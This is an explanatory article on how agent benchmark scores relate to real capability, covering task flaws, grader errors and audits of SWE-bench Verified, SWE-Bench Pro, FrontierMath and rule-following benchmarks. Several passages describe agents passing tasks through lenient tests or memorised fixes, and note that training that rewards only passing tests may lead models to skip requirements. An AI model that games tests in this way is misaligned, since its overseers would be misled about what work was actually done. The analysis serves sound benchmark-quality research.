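# Task quality and task selection in AI agent benchmarks: what makes a score track real capability

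## What does an agent benchmark's score claim?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, together with the software that runs it. For example, to find out why a program crashes, the model writes a command, the software executes it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes another command. This repeats until the model stops or time runs out. The software, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, gives the model its tools, its standing instructions and any memory it has between steps.

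An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for AI agents, each with a working environment and a way to grade the result. When AI companies release a model, they report its pass rate, the share of attempts that the grader accepts. A May 2026 entry on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs done by typing commands at a terminal, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 83.4%. This means that the benchmark's grading software accepted 83.4% of the attempts at a specific list of tasks. Most readers would conclude that the agent can do about five in six jobs of this sort, but that follows only if several other things are also true.

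### The parts of a task

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) compares a task to a timed exam with five parts. The instruction is the text the agent gets. The environment is the machine the agent works on, in practice a packaged copy of a small computer system with the necessary files and programs installed. The reference solution (also "oracle" or "gold patch") is an answer that the task's author supplies and believes is correct. The grader decides whether the agent passed once it has stopped, and can be software tests, a check of the files or database the agent left behind, a second model acting as judge, or a person. The resource budget limits the time, memory, processors and tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) that an attempt may use. Budgets vary a lot even within one benchmark. Each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 has its own time limit, and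 the limits range from 600 to 12,000 seconds according to *A²E* (2026), a paper on software for auditing agents.

SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark of programming tasks, takes these parts from records of software maintenance on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in shared repositories (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). When someone finds a bug in an open-source program or wants a new feature, they file an issue. A programmer writes a change that resolves it, often adds tests to show that the change works, and submits everything as a pull request, which the maintainers merge if they approve. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that both resolved an issue and edited test files. They then ran each candidate's tests before and after applying the programmer's change, and discarded candidates that would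 not install or run, or in which no test went from failing to passing. They also excluded tasks whose tests called functions or classes that the solution had introduced, since nobody could guess those names from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks.

Each surviving pull request becomes a task with four parts. The instruction is the issue text, which averages 195 words. The environment is the repository just before the fix, typically about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code. The reference solution is the programmer's change, excluding the test files. The grader is the set of tests in the files that the programmer edited or added. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass after the fix. The others are regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix and so catch changes that break something else. The agent doesn't see any of the tests, and it passes the task only if they all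 pass.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints a small example from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's login code could query the database even when there was no username to look up. The reference solution adds two lines that make the login code return immediately if the username or password is missing.

Running the tests before and after the human fix is a useful quality check because it shows that the task has a solution and that the grader accepts it. But it doesn't show whether the grader would accept other correct solutions an agent might find, or whether it would reject wrong ones.

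SWE-bench's raw material does not supply a resource budget, so the testers had to choose one. Jimenez and colleagues first tested models that were not acting as agents. They gave each model the issue and some files retrieved by keyword search, and asked for a patch. Claude 2, a leading model of that year, resolved 1.96% of the issues when the retrieved text was limited to 13,000 tokens and 1.22% when the limit was 50,000, so the limit affected the score even in this simple setting.

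Multiple-choice questions are much easier to grade than agent tasks, because the author has listed every possible answer in advance. The grader compares one letter with another and goes wrong only if the answer key is wrong. The score from guessing is also known, since random guesses among four options are right 25% of the time on average. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent's answer has no fixed form. It may be prose, code or a set of edited files, and the agent produces it inside an environment that can itself have faults. Two correct patches for the same bug may have no lines in common, and Jimenez and colleagues consider it a strength of SWE-bench that a model may find a solution unlike the reference. The grader therefore has to test the work for properties, and the test writer must pick properties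 that every correct solution has and no incorrect one has. Otherwise the grader may reject work that does the task, which is a false fail, or accept work that doesn't, which is a false pass.

### From verdict to capability

Educational testing has dealt with this sort of problem for decades. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, bring over two of its ideas. From the measurement theorist Messick they take the principle that validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score, and not to the test itself. From Kane they take the picture of a chain of inferences running from performance to conclusion, where each link needs evidence of its own. For an agent benchmark the chain has four links:

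1. The grader's verdict reflects whether the agent did the task.
2. Doing the task reflects the capability.
3. The chosen tasks reflect the work that people want to know about.
4. The test conditions reflect the conditions of use.

Zhu and colleagues call the first link outcome validity. It holds when the grader gives a positive result if and only if the agent has succeeded at the task. It fails in a task that Hua and colleagues examined from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software work. The agent has to write a script that uploads a table of user records to cloud storage. The task's six tests would catch a script that doesn't run, puts its file in the wrong place or leaves the file empty, but none compares the uploaded rows with the table. Three scripts that Hua and colleagues had altered passed all six tests, but all three failed a single added check.

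The second link is what Zhu and colleagues call task validity, which means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to test. They give an example of failure from τ-bench, where the agent plays a customer-service clerk. Some of the airline requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. An agent that returns empty replies passes these tasks because it also changes nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that this do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The do-nothing agent passed without using any knowledge of the ticketing rules, even though the grader was arguably right that the bookings should have stayed as they were. Nobody could have calculated this floor from the task format, as one can with the 25% on a four-option quiz,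 so someone had to run the empty agent to find it.

A score's meaning also depends on which work it is supposed to represent. The target distribution is the set of tasks the score should represent, weighted by frequency or importance. For a claim about "software engineering" or "office work", this distribution is large and mostly unmeasured. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, mapped tasks from 43 agent benchmarks onto a US government catalogue of occupations and found them concentrated in the computing and mathematical field, which has 7.6% of US employment. Management got 1.4% of the benchmark examples, though Wang and colleagues class 88% of management work as digital. An average over those benchmarks therefore gives programming far too much weight to serve as a forecast for office work in general. Even within computing,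 *TerminalWorld* (2026), which introduces a rival to Terminal-Bench, argues that terminal tasks in existing benchmarks often differ from developers' daily work, so a high score may be weak evidence of routine competence.

Buchanan and colleagues give a clear example of the fourth link. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, a harness from Terminal-Bench's makers. Most of the gap closed when they extended the time limits to 32 times the standard, because the model had mostly been slow in Terminus-2. The original gap matters to a user who waits for the result, but is nearly irrelevant to one who leaves the agent running overnight.

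Links three and four together determine transfer, the degree to which benchmark results hold for tasks and conditions outside the benchmark. These links need their own evidence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that good evidence that an agent has a capability does not by itself show that a benchmark result will hold in practice.

### The quantity wanted and the quantity reported

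A little notation shows where the errors enter. Divide the work of interest into types, numbered *k*. Let $w_k$ be the weight of type *k* in the target distribution, with all the weights adding up to one, and let $s_k$ be the agent's true success rate on that type under the conditions of use. The quantity wanted is

$$V = \sum_k w_k\, s_k .$$

A benchmark with *n* tasks, one attempt at each, yields verdicts $g_i$, equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The quantity reported is their plain average:

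$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i .$$

Now sort the benchmark's tasks by type. Write $b_k$ for the share of the benchmark that belongs to type *k*, and $\bar g_k$ for the average verdict within that type. Then $S = \sum_k b_k\,\bar g_k$, and subtracting gives

$$S - V = \sum_k (b_k - w_k)\, s_k \;+\; \sum_k b_k\,(\bar g_k - s_k).$$

The first sum is the error from a wrong mix of tasks (link three). A type of work that the benchmark omits has $b_k = 0$ and contributes only to this sum. The second sum is the remaining error. The average verdict differs from the true success rate when the grader errs (link one), when an agent can pass without the capability or fail despite having it (link two), when the test conditions differ from use (link four), and by chance, since every benchmark is finite. If the types are broad, the benchmark may also contain the easier tasks of a type, which is link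 three again within that type.

These errors can push a score in opposite directions. Suppose a job is 20% fixing bugs and 80% answering colleagues' questions about code, and an agent succeeds at 70% of the bug fixes and 30% of the questions. Its success rate on the whole job is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 38%. A benchmark with 90% bug fixes would give a score of 66% with a perfect grader. If the grader wrongly rejects one in seven correct bug fixes, the score drops to 57%. Fixing the grader is an improvement, but it moves the score further from 38%. A pass rate can therefore be close to the right value because two errors offset each other.

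Sampling theory supports generalizing from a benchmark score only to the population from which the benchmark's items were drawn. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) considers prediction benchmarks, such as those for labeling images, and distinguishes a model's average error on the test set from its expected error in the population. The first is a fair estimate of the second if the test data are independent of the models (so no training on them), the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them, though weaker versions of these conditions can suffice. SWE-bench's tasks, for example, come from 12 popular Python projects, and Jimenez and colleagues preferred popular projects partly because these tend to be better maintained and better tested. Ten thousand more tasks from the same projects would make the estimate for those projects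 more precise but would not improve the estimate for other programming work.

### Three uses of a score

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general rule as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that measurements *M* of a set of models *F*, together with assumptions *A*, imply an inference *I*. Different inferences need different assumptions, and people draw at least three inferences from agent scores.

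Ranking agents is the least demanding claim a score can support. An error that lowers two agents' scores by the same amount doesn't change their order. But the agents must be tested under the same conditions. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the maintainers restored an agent called OB-1 to the leaderboard, in first place, only after its developers resubmitted scores with the correct time limits.

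There is decent evidence that bad tasks don't much change the broad ranking of agents. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a repaired version of 2.0, with changes to 28 of the 89 tasks, and Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places, and the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). The order of agents with close scores is less certain. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 in Codex is just ahead of Claude 5 Fable in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, by 83.4% to 83.1%. With both models in the same harness, Terminus 2, Claude 5 Fable leads by 80.4% to 78.2%. The margins of error overlap in both comparisons, so neither order is secure, and each entry ranks a model together with a harness. A buyer who wants the best agent for a particular job also needs the third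 link, because two agents can trade places when the mix of work changes.

A constant error is again harmless for tracking progress over time, but errors rarely stay constant. One cause is contamination, a model's exposure in training to the benchmark's tasks or solutions, which weakens the second link a little more with each generation of models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, its own selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks, partly because every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference fix or verbatim details of the problem statement for some tasks. False fails also matter more as agents improve. They hardly affect a score of 2%, but they may account for many of the remaining failures when scores are near the top of the scale.

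Benchmarks also change between versions. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers reset time limits, processors and memory, fixed tasks, and removed those that agents had saturated. Removing tasks that nearly every agent solves lowers the average score even if no agent has got worse, so comparing scores across versions means little without rerunning the old agents. Harnesses change too. The SWE-bench team reports that SWE-agent, which it describes as the first agent system for software engineering, scored 12.47%, while Claude 2 scored 1.96% working from retrieved files. Part of that rise may come from the harness, but we can't tell how much from the two figures alone.

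Predicting success at work is the hardest use of a score because it requires all four links, and scores must have the right level as well as the right order. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies two standard checks from measurement theory to agents. Content validity means that the evaluation covers the full scope of the thing measured, not only an easily measured part. Predictive criterion validity means that the score predicts performance in real deployment, which can be checked by comparing scores with deployment results. Hua and colleagues note that SWE-bench leaves out code review and deployment. An agent could pass 80% of SWE-bench while reviewers rejected a large part of its code, so a team can't assume from the score that it could merge a similar share of the agent's patches.

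## What makes a task a fair test?

A failed attempt counts against an agent only if a capable agent could have passed the same task. So the instruction must state or imply everything the grader requires, and the task must be possible in the environment provided. The reference answer must be correct, and the grader must accept any valid solution, including ones the task's author did not think of. A pass is good evidence of capability only if the grader checks enough of the work to fail incomplete solutions.

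*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) offers a thought experiment for programming tasks. Several competent programmers who know the project each write a correct fix from the instruction alone, without seeing the tests or the original fix. If the tests would reject any of these fixes, the tests are overspecified, meaning they demand something the instruction leaves open.

### Demands the agent can't see

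One SWE-bench Verified task comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its companion tool, pyreverse, draws diagrams of the classes in a program. Pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, and the issue was a request to include them in the diagrams. The programmer who added this feature wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that adds the feature without a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

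The filter that Jimenez and colleagues set up against such function names did not catch this task (pylint-4551), and the three software experts who reviewed it for SWE-bench Verified also let it through.

Tests can also check for fixes that the instruction doesn't mention, as in a task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The task (sympy-18199) comes from a pull request that fixed three separate issues with `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds the numbers *x* for which $x^n$ leaves the same remainder as *a* on division by *p*. The instruction describes only one of these issues, which is that the function misses the root *x* = 0 when *a* is divisible by *p*. The tests cover all three, and OpenAI observed that models often made the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

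OpenAI calls the pylint tests too narrow because they accept only one way of doing the task, and the sympy tests too wide because they also require work outside the task.

Faults in the environment are easier to understand. OpenAI noticed that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or Python version, whatever the agent had written. A tight limit isn't a fault if the agent knows about it. In FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the model can run Python code and submits its answer as a small program. The instructions reprinted in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* include a 30-second limit on this program's running time, so a model that submits a slower one has made a mistake.

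### How much of SWE-bench Verified is flawed?

OpenAI's examples come from an audit it published in February 2026. The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers judged that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description: 35.5% because of narrow tests, 18.8% because of wide tests, and 5.1% because of other problems.

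The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because its model kept failing them. Models tend to fail tasks whose tests reject correct work, so a sample of failed tasks will contain many broken ones. The percentages correspond to 49, 26 and 7 tasks, or 82 of the benchmark's 500 (16.4%). If the reviewers were right, that is the minimum share of flawed tasks, since it counts all 362 unaudited tasks as sound. Some of those are probably flawed too. Tests that check too little make a task easier, so o3 would have passed and the task would have escaped the audit. The model may also have met some unstated demands by luck or from memory.

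*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an earlier report for the research institute Epoch AI, gave a much lower estimate of the share of flawed tasks, between 5% and 10%. Brand and Denain read 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions on the leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. Applying this rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark, and they reached 10% by extending it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved. They assumed that a task is sound if most of the submissions solved it. OpenAI's reviewers also found a higher rate of flaws among hard tasks (59% against 35%), perhaps because six people reading a task have more chances to notice a flaw.

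Aggarwal and Hu checked all 500 tasks in November 2026. They had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's instruction and tests, and they counted a task as overspecified only if both models rated it so. This flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. On a separate group of tasks with a known status, the pair had caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. If those error rates hold for the whole benchmark, the corrected share is

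$$\frac{0.234 - 0.043}{0.893 - 0.043} \approx 0.22,$$

which is nearly the same. But the tasks with a known status were clear cases, and the accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

The share of tasks flagged also depends heavily on which tasks are sampled. The flags cover 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved.

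Since the two models only read text, Aggarwal and Hu also ran code. They collected 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 submissions on flagged tasks, all of which had failed only the tests for the new behavior. A model then loosened the disputed requirement in each task's tests, and 61% of the patches passed. Looser tests let more patches through even if the original tests were fine, so Aggarwal and Hu also had tests loosened for tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. The difference is decent evidence that the flags identify real problems. It doesn't show that 61% of the failed patches on flagged tasks were correct, because a patch may be wrong in the part that the looser tests no longer check.

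### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks also drawn from the history of code repositories. It withdrew this advice in July after a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents with access to the repository investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers formed their own view of each task before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter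 didn't flag, so both counts leave out any broken tasks among them.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories.

| Fault | What is wrong | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They enforce details of the implementation that the instruction doesn't give | False fail |
| Underspecified prompt | It omits requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer | False fail |
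| Low-coverage tests | They check too little of the requested feature | False pass |
| Misleading prompt | It points to the wrong behavior or contradicts the tests | False fail |

Narrow tests are now labeled "overly strict", and wide tests are now labeled "underspecified prompt". The second label implies that the fault lies in the instruction rather than the tests. Both "wide tests" and "underspecified prompt" fit the sympy task, because one could fix it either by deleting tests or by adding the two missing issues to the instruction.

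The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review chose it in 4.1%. Engineers were also more likely to give a task several labels, so the boundaries between the categories are not very firm.

### How agents pass broken tasks

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro at the time was 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones, or at least 56 if the lower count of 200 is right. "Broken" therefore means that the verdict is poor evidence of whether the agent did the work, not that the task is impossible to pass.

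The simplest reason a wrong solution passes is that the tests cover too few cases. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a task that asks for a new way to assign values to part of a list, including in reverse order. One agent's patch copies the values across one at a time. It passed because the official tests only take the new values from a separate list, where this method works. But if a program uses the patch to reverse a list in place, it overwrites values that it still needs, and [1, 2, 3] becomes [1, 2, 1].

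Yao and colleagues looked for such cases systematically. For each patch that had passed, a model wrote extra tests for requirements in the instruction, keeping only those the reference solution passed. A second model removed tests that demanded something the instruction didn't ask for. On SWE-Bench Pro, 219 of 751 passing attempts (29.2%) failed at least one of the remaining tests. That is much more than one would expect from OpenAI's 9.4%, but the figures measure different things. Yao and colleagues count attempts rather than tasks, and they overturn a pass for a single missed requirement.

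Overspecified tests are harder to pass, but agents pass them fairly often. The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved on average 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, compared with 88% of the rest. Some unstated requirements are easy to guess. Four of the flagged tasks came from the group that Aggarwal and Hu had labeled as sound, though their tests do require arbitrary choices, such as a fixed order for a list after duplicates are removed. Nearly all the top submissions passed these tests anyway, so most agents seem to make the same choices as the original programmer.

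A model can also pass a task by remembering details that the instruction leaves out. The tests for the Django task django-14725 require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and in its written reasoning it recalled that Django had added a parameter of this name in about version 4.1. It also solved 30 other tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Contamination contributed to these passes, and an equally skilled programmer who had never read Django's release notes would probably have failed.

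### Why mined tasks go wrong

OpenAI traces many of these faults to the source material. People wrote the issues and pull requests to work with each other, and the issue text was often only the start of a long exchange between the person reporting a bug and the project's maintainers. The programmer who wrote the tests usually wanted to confirm that one particular change worked. Tests written for that purpose can call a helper function by name without harm, but this causes problems when a benchmark uses the same tests to grade someone else's solution.

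*PAIChecker* (2026) reports that the pull request doesn't match the issue in 68 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (13.6%). Some pull requests do more than the issue asked for. Others only supplement or repair an earlier pull request for the same issue, so the agent gets the full issue while the tests come from only part of the fix. In some cases a maintainer asked for more details, and the reporter replied with code that the task's instruction doesn't include. The people involved could read the whole discussion, so none of this was a problem for them.

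Adding the missing details to the instruction helps only up to a point. SWE-Bench Pro tasks include extra sections listing requirements, function names and function inputs, which should prevent failures like the one with `get_annotation`. Aggarwal and Hu's two models still flagged 258 of its 731 tasks (35%) as overspecified, although nobody has measured how often they flag tasks wrongly on this benchmark.

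OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write benchmarks specifically to test models. An author who starts from scratch can write the instruction and the tests together and check each test against the instruction. Tasks written this way don't rely on old discussions with missing information, and they have no published fix that a model could have memorized. DeepSWE is a benchmark of this kind, with 113 original tasks in 91 code repositories and hand-written tests meant to accept any working solution.

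Yet DeepSWE did worse than the mined benchmarks in Yao and colleagues' audit. They overturned 43.5% of the passes on DeepSWE, compared with 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the DeepSWE attempts came from several models and the others from one. The tasks also differ in size. According to Brand and Denain, the people who screened SWE-bench Verified thought 91% of its tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and a small bug fix has few requirements to overlook. DeepSWE asks for larger features, so the task writer has to think of many more things to test. Writing tasks from scratch avoids the mismatch between issue and pull request, but the writer still has to anticipate how a solution might fall short. With mined tasks, a mature project's existing tests at least give some protection against breaking old behavior.

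### When the reference answer is wrong

There is some evidence that a mined bug fix is correct, because maintainers merged it and the benchmark's authors ran it, but a mathematics problem's answer may rest entirely on the work of the person who solved it. Expert mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems, and others reviewed them. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then arranged second reviews of a random sample and found that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction.

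This turned out to be far too optimistic. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch released a new version in June that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, so the errors had affected 42% of them. Unless the early sample was very unlucky, the human reviewers had missed most of the errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls them "small but critical". Even a small error can invalidate a problem because the grader checks only the final answer. Scores rose across the board on the new version while the ranking of models stayed similar, as one would expect if correct answers had been marked wrong under the old key.

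A similar thing happens in tasks that ask a model to apply written rules. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, examined nine such benchmarks, most of which test plain question answering rather than agents. In one, RuleArena Tax, the model fills in a tax return. One step on the form is to subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is negative. In one case the subtraction gives −1,090, but the program that produced the reference answers carried the negative number forward, so the reference answer is a refund of $387. A model that followed the form would answer that the taxpayer owes $703, and the grader would mark it wrong.

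Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Xiao and Cai then regraded the same responses from three models, and each model gained between 15 and 25 accepted answers. The gap between Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B narrowed from 14 answers to 4, because Gemma had followed the rule more often in the cases where doing so had lost it the point.

Running the reference program again doesn't catch such errors, since it produces the same wrong answer each time. A faulty program can also produce a correct final answer. In another tax case, from a benchmark called DeonticBench, the rules allow $2,000 for the taxpayer and $2,000 for her dependent father. The reference program counts the father twice and omits the taxpayer. The total of $4,000 is still correct, but anyone who used the program as a worked example would learn the wrong rule.

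Conflicting answers are easier to detect because finding them takes no expert knowledge. Xiao and Cai searched PolicyGuardBench, which asks whether a sequence of actions breaks a policy, for test items with identical visible text but different labels. They found 60 groups of such items, covering 143 of 11,545 items. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text must disagree with at least 61 of these labels. It is unclear which labels are wrong, and the text may leave out whatever made the cases different.

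A grader can reject correct responses even when the reference answer is right. The grader for a tax benchmark in LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, deletes decimal points before it reads an amount, so it reads $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and compares that with a reference of $259,487. Fixing this and a smaller bug that affected answers of zero raised the number of accepted answers for three models from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91. Reading a few of the rejected responses would have revealed the problem.

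Graders in agent benchmarks can also apply the wrong rule. In a task from WorkArena++, a benchmark of office work in a web browser, the agent must schedule requests with gaps of no more than one hour, but the grader allows gaps of up to 24 hours. In TheAgentCompany, which simulates a small software firm, the agent must tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. The grader checks only the total cost, so Xiao and Cai got full credit for replies that gave the opposite of the correct budget decision. They built these cases by hand, so the examples show that the graders can fail but not how often they fail with real agents.

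### When ambiguity is fair

Real requests leave things out, and working out what someone wants is part of a programmer's job. Brand and Denain point out that the people who screened SWE-bench Verified kept the issues with a clear description and an unambiguous solution, so the benchmark is tidier than most engineers' daily work. Removing every ambiguity makes a task fairer but less realistic, so whoever writes the task has to decide which gaps an agent should be able to fill.

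A sensible way to decide whether a task is underspecified is to ask where the missing information is. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) treats a task as underspecified if something necessary appears only in the reference patch. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the repository because nearby code and the project's conventions often settle questions that the instruction leaves open. By this standard, an agent can be expected to find out how a project words its error messages, but not that a future helper function will be called `get_annotation`. *PAIChecker* is stricter and calls an issue unclear only if one of the project's maintainers also failed to understand it.

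Following a repository's conventions can even lead an agent to fail. In another Django task (django-16667), a date field crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The person who filed the issue wanted the crash fixed but didn't specify what the code should return instead. For other invalid dates, the field returns whatever the user submitted, so a careful programmer would probably do the same here. The tests accept only the string "0-0-0". This gap in the issue is unfair even though the repository contains evidence about how to fill it, because that evidence points to an answer the tests reject.

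People still disagree about which tasks are fair. Brand and Denain counted a task as invalid because its issue mentioned only negative hours while the tests also tried negative minutes. They chose a strict standard to get an upper estimate of the error rate. Aggarwal and Hu told their judging models that a correct fix should also handle closely related inputs, and by that rule the same task would probably be fair. Choices like this must explain some of the differences between published error rates.

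Yao and colleagues try to judge from models' behavior whether an unstated requirement is clear enough to enforce. Suppose the instruction implies a requirement *q* without stating it, and the official tests don't check it. A model skips *q* if most of its passing attempts fail a new test for *q*, and $\rho(q)$ is the share of models that skip it. If $\rho(q) \le 1/2$, they conclude that a reader can infer the requirement, and an attempt that misses it loses its pass. If $\rho(q) > 1/2$, they blame the instruction and let the pass stand. A requirement that the instruction states always counts, however many models miss it.

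One DeepSWE task shows why such a rule is useful. The instruction says a program should write its output to a file when the user gives a format and a file name separated by a colon. It doesn't specify what to do when the file name also contains a colon. The reference solution handles this case, but many agents' patches don't. It is hard to call the omission a plain error, though one could argue that a good engineer would have thought of the case.

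Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has weaknesses. Models may understand a requirement but skip it because their training rewarded only passing tests or the harness told them to make minimal changes. They may also all misread the instruction in the same way. And a majority vote can make an arbitrary choice look obvious. Aggarwal and Hu instructed their judges to flag a test that rejects any reasonable alternative, even if most developers would have chosen what the test requires. By this standard, the task that requires a list in a fixed order is unfair, though nearly every top agent got the order right, which suggests that a reader could infer it. The dispute over that task hardly affects a benchmark's average score, since almost every agent passes, but it matters more for the occasional agent that makes a different and equally good choice.

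Sometimes the missing information isn't anywhere in the material. RuleArena also has tasks about airline baggage fees, in which the rules permit several ways of assigning bags to allowances but don't specify which one the grader accepts. Telling the model to find the cheapest arrangement removes the ambiguity, but Xiao and Cai note that it also creates a new task, so responses to the original no longer count.

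Alternatively, a benchmark can test how an agent handles ambiguity by letting it ask for clarification. ShARC, a set of questions about rules and regulations, lets the model request more information instead of answering. Grading then requires correctly identifying when the model should ask. Xiao and Cai found two ShARC items with identical visible text but different reference answers, one "No" and the other a request for more information.

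## How do grading errors distort a score?

Narrow tests, wrong answer keys and lenient checks all produce either false fails or false passes. Let *p* be the share of attempts in which the agent really does the task, *s* the chance that the grader accepts correct work, and *f* the chance that it accepts incorrect work. The benchmark then reports a pass rate of

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. They call *s* the test's sensitivity and 1 − *f* its specificity.

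Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct work and 10% of incorrect work. An agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 82%, so the 10-point gap between them shrinks to 8. A perfect agent would score 90%, and one that fails every task would score 10%.

Writing the formula as $q = f + (s-f)\,p$ shows why. Measured scores can only range from *f* to *s*, and the gap between any two agents' scores is multiplied by *s* − *f*, which is 0.8 here. The two errors cancel at a true rate of 50%, so anyone who checked the grader on an agent that succeeds half the time would find its score exactly right.

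### Why strong agents suffer more from false fails

The next table applies the same grader to agents of different ability.

| True success rate | Reported pass rate | Share of passes that are false | Share of failures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 31% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 74% | 3% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 1% | 50% |
| 95% | 86% | 1% | 68% |

In the table, when an agent succeeds 20% of the time, nearly all its recorded failures are real. At 90%, half of them are correct work that the grader rejected, so a developer who reads the failures to find out what to improve will spend half the time on the grader's mistakes. Progress also looks slower than it is, because going from 80% to 90% halves the agent's real failures but only cuts recorded failures from 26% to 18%. False passes do more harm with weak agents, making up almost a third of recorded passes for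 the agent that succeeds 20% of the time.

Treating *s* and *f* as constants is a simplification. A test that requires an unguessable function name rejects nearly every correct solution to one task and has no effect on the others, so repeated attempts don't average out the error. The false-pass rate probably also rises with an agent's ability, because a strong agent's wrong answers are often nearly right and harder to catch.

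### When error rates differ between models

If a grader accepts the same share *s* of correct work and the same smaller share *f* of incorrect work from two agents, the better agent still gets the higher expected score, but the gap is smaller and harder to tell from chance. If these rates differ between the agents, the order can reverse. Suppose agent A succeeds on 80% of tasks and agent B on 85%, and the grader accepts 10% of incorrect work from either. Because B formats its answers unusually, the grader accepts only 85% of its correct work, compared with 95% of A's. A then scores 78% and B about 74%.

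Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case in which judging models reversed the order of two models. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind Qwen, and the judge Gemma 4 31B put it 11.5 points behind. A tie was outside the margin of error for both estimates.

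The judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large's *s* − *f* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, while Gemma 4's was 0.53 and 0.18. A judge that ignored correctness would get zero. These were small models answering exam questions, so the effect may be smaller or larger for agents, but the same thing can happen with any grader whose accuracy depends on whose work it is grading.

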